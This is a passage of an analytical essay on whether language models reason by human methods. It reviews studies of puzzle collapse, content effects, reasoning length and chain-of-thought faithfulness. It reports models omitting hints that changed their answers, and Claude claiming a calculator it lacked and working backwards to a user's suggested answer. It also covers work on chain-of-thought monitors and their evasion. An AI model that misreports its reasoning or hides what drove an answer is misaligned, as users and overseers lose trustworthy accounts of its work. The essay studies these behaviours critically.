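so 7 discs take 127 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767. Anyone who has this method and enough patience can solve the puzzle at any size.

Apple researchers used this puzzle and three others in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They compared models that reason in writing with similar models that don't, for example DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero. The researchers interpreted this collapse as a fundamental limitation that written reasoning only delays.

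A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argues that the test caused the collapse. Tens of thousands of moves can exceed the maximum length of a model's answer, and some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The reply also points out that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi needs many moves, but a fixed rule determines each one, whereas a river-crossing puzzle may need few moves but a lot of searching.

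The objections rule out the impossible puzzles and the longest answers as evidence. They don't explain failures on solvable puzzles whose answers would fit, but a collapse on those doesn't show that a model lacks the method either. Suppose a model follows the correct method and gets each move right with probability 0.999. Its chance of solving the whole puzzle is then

7 discs: 0.999^127 ≈ 0.88

10 discs: 0.999^1,023 ≈ 0.36

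15 discs: 0.999^32,767 ≈ 0

A person writing out 1,023 moves would probably also make a mistake. It would be more useful to know where a model makes its first mistake and whether it then continues with the correct method from the wrong position.

The reply recommends accepting solutions in other forms, such as a short program that prints the moves, to separate knowledge of an algorithm from the ability to execute it. A correct program would show that the model can express the method, but not that it carries the method out when it lists the moves itself. The original test comes closer to measuring that.

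### Likely and unlikely answers

Mistakes can also come from the task that a model was trained on. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues compare these mistakes to people's back pain and love of fatty food, which come from a mismatch between what people evolved for and how they live. They predicted that a network trained on next-word prediction would do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant, such as forming an acronym. They expected the probability of the question to have a smaller effect.

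A good test is a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "hello" becomes "uryyb". Someone who moves each letter back will decode a strange sentence as accurately as an ordinary one. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the texts correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. When McCoy and colleagues ran similar tests on OpenAI's o1 in 2024, it did far better overall, but it was still more accurate and used fewer tokens when the answer was likely.

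This is a strong test of the claim that a model only applies the rule, because the rule works equally well on likely and unlikely sentences. GPT-4 failed the test, but that does not show that it ignored the rule. It could hardly have produced improbable sentences from probability alone, so the 13% suggests that it was also doing some decoding.

People also combine calculation with expectations about text. Someone who has decoded "happy birthd" will probably guess the last two letters. But a person can stop guessing when the text turns out to be strange, and work letter by letter. If people's accuracy fell as steeply as GPT-4's on strange text, even with the alphabet in front of them and plenty of time, then the model and people would be alike in this respect. Otherwise, the drop suggests that expectations about text interfere with a model's calculation more than with a careful person's.

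### Logic and belief

People reason better when the logical answer agrees with what they already believe, which psychologists call a content effect. For example, the argument "all cats are animals and some animals are black, so some cats are black" has a true conclusion, but it does not follow from the premises. The flaw becomes obvious when "black" is replaced by "fish". In one study, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

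In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether the content of a problem affects models' reasoning as it does people's. They wrote new problems, so that models could not have memorised the answers, and gave them to people and to several models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. Both people and models were more likely to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. The models also tended to be more confident on the arguments that people judged faster, even after the researchers controlled for content and correctness.

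The Wason selection task is a harder puzzle. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, someone must turn over the D and the 7, since a D behind the 7 would break it, but most people choose the D and the 3. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. The models tested on this task also tended to do better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones.

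People and models tended to make different mistakes. People often chose the two cards that the rule mentions, D and 3. The models did this less often than people, but more often chose a card like F, which can't break the rule whatever is on its back. Lampinen and colleagues say this may indicate different processes, though they add that the models' mistakes depended somewhat on how the answers were scored. The content effect alone would suggest that people and models share a method, but the details of their errors count against that.

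Lampinen and colleagues suggest two explanations for the content effect. Models may copy the faulty inferences that people make in the training text, or people and models may both learn that believable statements are usually true, which helps people in everyday life and helps models predict text. Neither explanation requires models to follow the same steps as people. Under the first, models could repeat human errors without using the method that produced them, much as Siegler's pupils kept giving wrong answers they had once calculated by a method they no longer used. Lampinen and colleagues propose changing the training text to find out which features produce the effect.

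*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, a 2023 article, reports that such biases appeared in earlier models but disappeared in ChatGPT. Anyone who argues that models reason like people because they share people's biases would have to explain whether models stopped reasoning like people when the biases disappeared.

### Reasoning length and response time

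A single forward pass has nothing comparable to human response time, but a model that reasons in writing can use more tokens on some problems than on others.

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of tokens that DeepSeek-R1 wrote with the time people took on the same problems. The comparison covered seven kinds of task, according to *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026). Within a task, the average correlation was 0.57, so the number of tokens accounted for roughly a third of the variation in people's times. Across tasks, the correlation was 0.97. According to MIT News, arithmetic took people and models the least effort, and puzzles that required inferring how one coloured grid turns into another took the most.

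The figure of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because it rests on only seven averages, and tasks that differ so much in difficulty would probably come out in a similar order for many kinds of solver. The correlation within tasks is more informative, but it could partly reflect the length of the questions. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), a study of finding the best explanation for some facts, length alone correlated at 0.67 with people's response times. After the researchers removed the effect of length, the number of tokens that GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, wrote was still clearly related to people's times, so length doesn't fully explain the relationship.

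Critics accept the correlation but dispute what it means. Marin Dujmović compares people and models to a bird and a car. Both take longer on a longer journey, but that doesn't mean they travel the same way. De Varda and colleagues agree that the match doesn't establish a shared algorithm. They describe it as a match at the "rational level", meaning that both people and models spend more effort where a problem demands more. De Varda and his colleague Evelina Fedorenko told MIT News that this is one way the models think like humans, but that they still want to know whether the models represent information as the brain does.

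Ivan Vankov and colleagues suspect that the models have merely learned to be wordy on some kinds of problem. They point to long answers to questions as trivial as 2 + 2. They also changed GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning-effort setting, which had almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks.

Hu and Wang changed the same setting in that model and a smaller one, and found that the correlation with people's times stayed the same. They conclude that the models learned during training how much to write about each problem. The evidence for this is weak, because the setting hardly changed the number of tokens, and made practically no difference on arithmetic. Hu and Wang themselves say that a stable correlation is uninformative when the manipulation hasn't worked.

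Their comparison of individual sums is better evidence against mere wordiness. When the numbers were in digits, sums with a carry took people longer, and GPT-OSS-120B wrote more tokens for them. When the numbers were in words, the carry had no statistically significant effect on either measure. Hu and Wang treat this as a detailed match, but failing to detect an effect in two cases does not show that it is absent from both, and a carry adds a step to almost any method of working through a sum in writing.

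They also cite a finding that the average correlation with people's times fell from 0.64 in larger models to 0.34 in smaller models trained to imitate a larger model's written reasoning. Imitation was evidently not enough to reproduce the larger models' match with people. The larger models had learned through rewards for correct answers, which encourage a model to write more when a problem needs more work. The match is therefore more likely to come from the same problems being hard for both people and models than from models inheriting human methods.

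A stricter test would use problems that are equally hard with one human method but not with another. Both 98 + 47 and 76 + 47 involve two carries, so people who add in columns should find them about equally hard, while people who turn 98 + 47 into 100 + 45 should find that sum easier. If a model wrote less for sums with a number close to 100, and people who use this shortcut answered those sums faster, the match would be evidence about the model's method as well as the difficulty of the sums.

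### The order in which a network learns to add

People also usually learn the easier parts of arithmetic first. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar order in a single-layer transformer that they trained from scratch only on arithmetic. On five-digit additions, the model learned the units digit of the answer much faster than the other digits. It learned to add digits without a carry before it learned to use a carry, and it had the most trouble when one carry caused another.

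Qiu and colleagues also report that methods that help human learners improved the network's accuracy. They tried formats such as writing a product backwards, units first, and writing out intermediate products before the final answer. They conclude that models and people may share cognitive processes in arithmetic.

The order in which models learn the digits is weak evidence that they use human methods. The units digit depends on only two digits of the question, while every other digit can also depend on the columns to its right, so almost any learner would master the units first. Writing the units first helps any system that produces one digit at a time, because it can work out each carry before it needs it. A network trained on examples that include human working may well pick up the human steps, but that is little evidence of what a chatbot does without such training.

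The network's trouble with chains of carries tells us more. Compare these sums:

44,442 + 55,555 = 99,997

44,447 + 55,555 = 100,002

In some sums, changing one units digit changes every digit of the answer because a carry passes through every column. A pupil who works from right to left only has to apply the same carrying rule five times. The network writes the leading digit first, and Qiu and colleagues found that each of its attention heads attended to only three neighbouring columns, too few to determine whether a carry will arrive from the units column. On these sums, the school method and the network's method should produce different mistakes, even though the pupil and the network both learned to handle the units first.

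## Whether the written steps are the steps that produce the answer

Qiu and colleagues' network had to write the leading digit of a sum first. A chatbot that reasons in writing can instead start with the units and note each carry, so its text shows column addition. The chatbot is also doing column addition if each digit it writes depends on the carry it noted before.

### Why the text could be the method

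The best argument that written reasoning is the method rests on the limits of a forward pass. Suppose someone asks a model to start with 3 and then, 40 times over, square the number, add 1 and keep only the last two digits. The first results are

3 → 10 → 1 → 2 → 5 → 26 → 77 → 30 → 1

A model has little room to do 40 rounds of this in one pass, but if it writes down every result, each round needs only a pass or two. A model that gets the answer right only when it writes the steps is apparently using them. To check this, someone can change the 26 to 27. The sequence then continues 27 → 30 → 1 and stays one step ahead, so a model that relies on its text should finish with 26 instead of 5.

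The random sampling of tokens also supports this argument. A model that could solve a sum by pairing or by a formula may sample a first word that commits it to pairing. The activations before sampling did not determine which word would be chosen, so later passes can get this information only from the text.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests thinking of written reasoning as a scratchpad that helps with memory and planning, rather than as a narrative of everything the model does. A pupil's rough working also leaves out a great deal, but she would get stuck without it.

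The example also shows a weakness in the argument. After the second result, the numbers repeat every six steps, so a network that had learned this could find the fortieth number by calculating a remainder. The models that tracked shuffles found shortcuts of this kind. If a shortcut fits into one pass, the limit on successive operations doesn't prove that a model needs its written steps, and for most problems nobody knows whether such a shortcut exists.

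### How text can accompany a computation done elsewhere

A model might compute its answer before it writes anything and then write steps that lead to it. It might also use the extra forward passes for a calculation that the written steps don't show, since later passes can read the activations at earlier tokens as well as the tokens themselves. The exact wording might also carry information that a human reader would miss.

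According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a model may process several pathways at once in its activations while the text corresponds to only one. Claude does this kind of parallel work within a single pass when it adds 36 and 59, using a rough path and an exact one.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested whether the answers of a model with 175 billion parameters depended on its written reasoning. The model wrote about four sentences of reasoning before answering each multiple-choice question. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, but on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

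The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When they changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, so in this case its answer clearly depended on the written number.

To look for hidden calculation, researchers replaced the model's written reasoning with rows of dots. The dots gave the model extra forward passes but no information, and its accuracy did not improve. Rewording the reasoning also made little difference, so the model was probably not hiding information in its phrasing. The result with dots may not hold for other models. *Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs* suggests that almost any sequence of characters gives a model some useful computation, compared with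 answering immediately.

One of the 2023 results shows that reasoning can influence a model's answers without making many more of them right, so improved accuracy is not a reliable test of whether the reasoning matters. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet cutting it short changed the model's answers more than on any other test except AQuA.

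### Easy problems and hard ones

Lanham and colleagues suspected that models lean on their text mainly when they can't manage without it. They gave models of different sizes sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and compared the answers with and without reasoning. The larger the model and the easier the sum, the more often the two answers agreed. For one sum of eight numbers, the largest model wrote:

(95 + 86) + (98 + 42) + (16 + 63) + (58 + 34) = 181 + 140 + 79 + 92 = 492

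A person might well do it this way. When there were only two numbers to add, a large model was more likely to reach the same total without writing any steps, so in those cases the written steps may not have produced the answer.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this more thoroughly, mainly on Gemma 2 9B. They took questions the model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. On GSM8K (grade-school word problems), they changed a number or an operation. On MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), they added things like a confident assertion of a wrong answer.

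| Test | Model's usual accuracy (%) | Altered step led to a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 40.9 |

Since the alterations differed between tests, the table alone doesn't show that difficulty was the cause. Jia and Mu therefore also changed numbers in the multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard. The error carried through to the answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the same kind of change on GSM8K. Two people checked 500 of the continuations without knowing their labels and agreed on every case about whether the error had carried through.

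The low figure for GSM8K is easy to misread. The original question is still in the model's input, so the model can use it to correct the planted error (Randy drew five pictures, not seven) and continue. A pupil could make the same correction without mentioning it. Ignoring a planted error shows that the model could reach the answer without following the written steps, but it may still have used its own, correct steps when nobody interfered.

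The high figures are also imperfect evidence that the written steps produce the answer. The largest error rate among the MMLU subjects, 53.7%, was for global facts, which usually requires little calculation. If a model reads that option B is clearly correct and then chooses B, the text has influenced its choice without serving as a step in a method. The arithmetic problems are better evidence because changing a number led to a wrong result. In a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, fewer errors carried through to the answers than in Gemma, so these rates also depend on training.

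In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined when the answer first became available, without changing the text. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. At many points in the reasoning, they used a probe to predict the final answer from the activations so far. They also interrupted the model and made it answer, and they asked another model whether the text had reached a conclusion.

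On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before a reader could tell the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the reader's. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions, the model wrote some of its reasoning after it had settled on an answer.

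The forced answers matter because the model itself produces them, so the probe cannot have worked them out. Boppana and colleagues also used the probe to stop the reasoning early, which saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. Most of the text on the easier questions therefore contributed almost nothing to the choice of answer. But these were multiple-choice questions, where a model can settle on an option early by recall or elimination, whereas a proof needs every step.

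Some of the apparent deliberation was real. Passages in which a model backtracked or described a sudden insight appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot. It is less clear whether the shifts happened at the same point as those passages. People also write out working for answers they already know, to check them or because a teacher asks for it, so settling on an answer early does not in itself distinguish a model from a person.

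Models can also choose an action early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict from a model's activations, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would call an external tool. Changing the activations along the direction they had found reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning that followed often justified the new decision.

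### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Another way to test written reasoning is to bias the prompt toward an answer and see whether the reasoning mentions the bias. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with questions from BIG-Bench Hard, using biases such as worked examples whose answers followed a pattern, or an answer attributed to an authority. According to Lanham and colleagues, the models gave answers in line with the bias but gave other reasons for them.

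In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the test to models trained to reason in writing. They used six kinds of hint and measured how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had influenced the answer. The rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 498 questions. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed a particular wrong answer, and another was that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. When models switched to the suggested answer, the rate at which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

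Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. He attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a looser standard for acknowledgment. His two ways of scoring the same responses gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. No single percentage therefore measures how faithful a model's reasoning is, although both studies found that models often leave out something that changed the answer.

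Models omit the hint more often from their final answers, which are the part users see, than from their reasoning. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Omitting a helpful hint is more worrying for anyone judging a model's method, because the model could give a correct solution with no sign that the hint had pointed to it.

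Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint makes an explanation incomplete, but not necessarily unfaithful. In responses that never mentioned the hint, they replaced all the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning text had contributed to it. In some models, more than half of the responses that failed the hint test passed at least one other test of faithfulness. Giving the models more computation when they answered also raised the share of responses that disclosed the hint, to 90% in some settings.

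The objection is sound because the two tests measure different things. One tests whether the text lists the causes of the answer, and the other tests whether the text is itself a cause. A model could take a professor's suggestion, write an argument for it, and depend on that argument to reach the suggested option. The argument would help produce the answer, but a reader would be wrong to think that the model had written it without already favoring that option.

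A hint also makes the problem easy. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues distinguish reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it. A model can copy the hint "the answer is C" without mentioning it, but if using a hint requires calculation, the model may need to write the calculation out. In its review of earlier work, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Emmons and colleagues for the finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

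A follow-up, *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, adds that whether a model needs to write its steps depends on the model as well as on the difficulty of the task, so a problem that one model must work through in writing may be easy for another. It also reports that models often write steps they don't need. It suggests that this habit comes from later training and could disappear if developers trained models against systems that monitor their reasoning.

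### Three calculations traced inside Claude

These experiments all leave some doubt about what the network was doing while it wrote. Anthropic's researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it did three short calculations, using the same method they had used for 36 + 59.

In the first case, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a longer problem. The diagram showed it computing the square root of 64, which is 8, and using that to write 0.8. When the researchers told Claude they had already worked out the final answer, and varied the answer they suggested, it still computed the square root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct result. The written step matched something the network did. A person would probably do the same, since few people can find √0.64 without thinking of 64.

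In another problem, Claude needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, although it had none. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation and concluded that Claude was guessing. They could not rule out that their method had missed a calculation, and even a guess may have drawn on statistical knowledge of which values are likely.

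The last case was the same cosine problem, but the user claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude was going to multiply the cosine by 5, so it needed a cosine that would lead to 4:

4 ÷ 5 = 0.8

Claude wrote 0.8 as the value of the cosine, then multiplied it by 5 to get 4, the suggested answer. With the angle in radians, the true value of the cosine is about 0.755. When the researchers suppressed the features for the suggested answer, for the 5 or for dividing by 5, Claude became less likely to write 0.8. When they suggested a different answer, Claude's reasoning consistently ended at that answer instead.

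Working backwards from a known answer is also a human method, available to any pupil with an answer key. But Claude wrote out the forward method of finding the cosine and then multiplying. The intermediate result, 0.8, was in both the text and the network, and the network used it, but computed it by an operation that the text did not mention. Checking a model's written steps therefore requires finding out how it got each number as well as whether it used that number.

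The researchers chose these three examples with a good idea of what they would find, and they studied a small model that is no longer recent. They also couldn't explain why Claude attended to the user's answer. Other researchers are trying to detect such cases automatically. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) describes a detector that translates a model's activations into words and tracks how the relevant ones develop as the model reasons. It outperformed existing detectors on two benchmarks, but the researchers advise treating its output as a diagnostic aid and not as the true explanation.

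### Whether activity inside the network follows the approach

Researchers can trace a single number like 0.8 through a network, but a mathematical solution usually follows a broader plan. In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) investigated whether activity inside a model differs according to that plan. They use "approach" to mean a reusable solution pattern, such as checking a finite list of cases. The same approach can work in geometry and in number theory, and one topic can require many approaches.

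The researchers tested eight open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 3,800 problems from five sources, ranging from grade-school sums to competition mathematics. Each model wrote a solution to every problem. The researchers then fed each problem and its solution back through the same model in a single pass and recorded the activations at the reasoning tokens. This is reasonable because a transformer that reads the same tokens computes essentially the same activations as when it wrote them.

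They summarised each solution in a long list of numbers, which they call a signature. It has three entries for each recorded component of the network. Two are averages of how large the component's activations were, and the third is

importance = average size of activations × sensitivity

where the sensitivity measures how strongly the probability of the written tokens depends on that component's weights. For each of the 40 combinations of a model and a source, a program sorted the signatures into between 5 and 12 clusters. It had no information about topics or about which answers were right.

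This produced 225 clusters, which were weakly separated. Their average score was 0.204, where 1 means perfect separation and values around 0 mean overlap. But in all 40 combinations, the real clusters were better separated than each of 200 random groupings with the same sizes.

To find out what the clusters had in common, Goudarzi and colleagues gave the five most central solutions from each one to two judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. A cluster passed if at least four of the five solutions followed the same specific approach; sharing only a topic didn't count. Claude passed 82.2% of the clusters and GPT-5.4 77.3%. Claude passed 6.2% and GPT-5.4 11.2% of the control sets, which each contained five solutions drawn at random from other clusters of the same model and source.

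One cluster contained problems from precalculus, geometry, algebra and number theory. One problem was to find the smallest perimeter that two different isosceles triangles can share if they have the same area and their bases are in the ratio 8 to 7. Another was about the roots of a cubic equation. In each solution, the model turned the conditions into equations, eliminated variables and solved what was left.

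Next, the researchers asked each model to solve each of 50 problems by different valid approaches. The solutions fell into at least two clusters for 60% to 96% of the problems, depending on the model. When the researchers only reworded a problem, the solution stayed in its original cluster 70% to 84% of the time for seven of the eight models, but only 48% of the time for Mistral 7B.

They conclude that models organise their internal mathematical computation by approach. If they are right, this would be some of the broadest evidence that models use the approaches shown in their written steps. There are several reasons to doubt that the evidence shows this.

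The judges were language models that read the solutions, not the activations, so their verdicts are about the approach shown in the text. They also read only the five solutions nearest the centre of each cluster. Those five may not be typical for one competition source, where clusters held 240 solutions on average.

The control was also fairly weak. The five solutions from a real cluster were similar by the researchers' measure, while the five in a control set were a random mixture. Solutions that are similar in almost any way, such as length or number of equations, might share an approach more often than a random mixture would.

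For comparison, Goudarzi and colleagues also grouped the same solutions by the words they contained. Of these text clusters, 81.8% consisted mainly of a single topic, compared with 36.9% of the activation clusters. The researchers infer that the text is organised by topic and the activations by approach.

But they never asked the judges whether the text clusters shared an approach. A cluster can easily have both a single topic and a single approach. All 43 activation clusters from GSM8K have one topic, because the source has only one topic label, and Claude still found a shared approach in 39 of them. The text clusters might have shared an approach just as often. If so, we would have learned little about the approach from the activations that we couldn't learn by reading the solutions.

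The experiment with different approaches is also less decisive than the percentages suggest, because the two measures are not comparable. For the reworded problems, the researchers checked each solution separately. For the different approaches, they counted a problem if any of its two or three solutions landed in a different cluster from the others, which gives chance more opportunities. In the smallest Qwen model, 28% of rewordings moved a solution out of its cluster. Suppose that asking for a particular approach had disturbed the model no more than this, and that the moves were independent. The chance that three solutions would all stay in the original cluster would be

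0.72³ ≈ 0.37

so about 60% of problems with three approaches would have counted as shifts anyway, and over 40% of those with two. The measured figure was 64%. For Ministral 8B, the same reasoning predicts 30% to 45%, and the measured figure was 94%. The result is convincing for Ministral but weak for the smallest Qwen.

A larger problem is that each signature describes the network while it writes a solution. If a model recalls that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 and then writes out the pairing solution, its signature describes the network as it writes that solution, even though pairing did not produce the answer. A signature is also an average over the whole solution, so it omits the order of the steps and any intermediate results, such as 19 × 39.

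One could test this by giving a model the answer in advance and asking it to write a solution using a certain approach. If the signature fell in the same cluster as when the model had to find the answer itself, the clusters would reflect the text more than how the model solved the problem. Goudarzi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified a circuit for any approach, and propose disrupting the components associated with a cluster to see whether the model then fails mainly on problems that need that approach. Until someone does this, their study is good evidence that a network's activity varies with the kind of solution it is writing, but only suggestive evidence that the solution describes how the network found the answer.

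### Reasoning steps that a model already has

A model that reasons in writing also has to decide when to check a result, go back or set a smaller goal. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) examines whether base models, which are trained only to predict text, can already take these steps.

Researchers studied nine pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a version of it trained to reason. They first used each reasoning model's activations to sort the sentences it wrote into 5 to 15 categories. For each category, they then found a direction in the base model's activations that pushed the base model towards the same kind of step. Finally, they built a hybrid in which the base model writes and the reasoning model processes the same text. Wherever the two models would produce different next tokens, the program uses the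 reasoning model's activations to select a category and pushes the base model in the direction for that category.

In one pair, the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, solved 69.5% of GSM8K problems, the hybrid solved 95.5%, and the reasoning model solved 97.2%. On harder competition problems, the same three models solved 61.1%, 81.8% and 95.8%. Over three mathematics tests, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models on average for the four models that had learned to reason purely by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for the four that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning.

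Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones. Their controls support part of this conclusion. When they chose the categories at random, the hybrids closed only 20% to 28% of the gap. With random directions, the hybrids did worse than the base model alone.

The reasoning model still contributes a lot to the hybrid, however, because it determines where to intervene and with which category. Venhoff and colleagues argue that this can't amount to passing on the answers, because the program changes only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. But changing 10% of a 300-token solution involves 30 choices among as many as 15 categories, which is more than enough information to specify a number. Their stronger argument is that they trained the directions to produce general kinds of step, and the design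 gave the hybrid no code for answers. They also admit that the low figure for imitation could mean they failed to find the right directions.

If the conclusion is right, it supports Pachocki's view that later training mostly makes use of what a model learned from predicting text. Venhoff and colleagues cite work that found checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards in both expert humans and strong language models. People's worked solutions are a likely source of the models' habits, although the experiment doesn't trace them to any text.

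The steps it identifies are also broad enough to cover different methods. A model and a person may both pause to check that 19 × 39 is 741, but the person might multiply 20 by 39 and subtract 39, while the model might redo the whole multiplication using partial rules and circular representations of numbers. The origin of the steps is more complicated for the models that imitated DeepSeek-R1, because any new steps they learned came from another model's text.

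## Why models' accounts of their own methods are contested

While studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, Anthropic's researchers told it to give the sum in one word, and it answered 95. They then asked it to explain briefly how it got that, and it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). But when the researchers traced the 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before, which roughly estimated the total and separately looked up the last digit.

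The reply is partly right, since the network does look up 6 + 9, but it doesn't carry a 1 or add the tens separately.

According to the researchers, Claude learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, which usually describe the school method, but it developed its own method for adding.

This is plausible, but it is an inference. The researchers traced how Claude produced the token "95", not the words "carried the 1", so they did not observe where the explanation came from. Claude could also, in principle, give an accurate account, because the forward passes that write the explanation can read activations left over from working out the answer. But it would have had to learn to use those activations to describe its method, and worked examples written by people would not have taught it to do that.

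### Explaining an answer or justifying it

The question "how did you get that?" can be a request for a method or for a justification. A teacher who asks it often wants to know why the answer is right, and Claude's reply is a good justification of 95. A pupil who knows 6 + 9 by heart might likewise say that 10 and 5 make 15, although she simply recalled the answer. If Claude understood the question this way, it was justifying its answer and did not misreport its method.

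Claude's wording counts somewhat against this reading, since "I added" and "carried" sound like an account of what happened, but worked solutions often use the first person too. A better test would ask Claude for a proof that the answer is 95 and, separately, for the operations it used, perhaps with several descriptions to choose from. If Claude still said it had carried, ambiguity in the question would no longer excuse that answer. The published exchange used only one wording, so it can't settle the matter. Even on the charitable reading, a user who asked how Claude adds still wouldn't know.

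Newer models raise the opposite problem. Anthropic published its account of the two paths in March 2025, and a later model's training data may include it. Such a model could correctly output that it combines an estimate with a last digit without using any information about its own calculation.

### How well people know their own methods

In a study that the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% preferred the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have affected their choice.

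Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an older experiment on problem solving. Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within a minute. Asked how they thought of it, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even when pressed. One participant, a psychology professor, said the idea came with an image of monkeys swinging from trees.

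People can even explain choices they did not make, which psychologists call choice blindness. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenters sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some justified the choice by citing details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

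K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon drew a less pessimistic conclusion from the research on verbal reports. They argued that people can reliably report information they are attending to, especially if they speak while working or straight after a short task. Reports become unreliable when an experimenter asks about causes people never attended to, such as the position of the stockings, or asks them to theorise about why they did something.

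Adding two-digit numbers in one's head mostly meets Ericsson and Simon's conditions, since someone who carries a 1 has to keep it in mind. Siegler's timings supported what children said about their methods, which suggests that people can report quite accurately how they do sums. Human confabulation is therefore not enough to excuse Claude's answer, because Claude was wrong about the steps of a calculation, while the shoppers were wrong about an influence they hadn't noticed.

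On the other hand, Claude produced 95 in a single pass, which is more like recalling that 6 + 9 is 15 than like working through columns. People can't say much about how they recall a number either. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is closer to a person thinking aloud.

### What an accurate report would need

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give a clearer example of imitation. They asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini described brainstorming, picturing the animals on the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times, though it had no means of reading aloud. Some of its other claims could loosely correspond to something in the network, such as activations that represent elephants' features, but Comșa and Shanahan think it far more likely that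 Gemini was mimicking how writers talk about their work.

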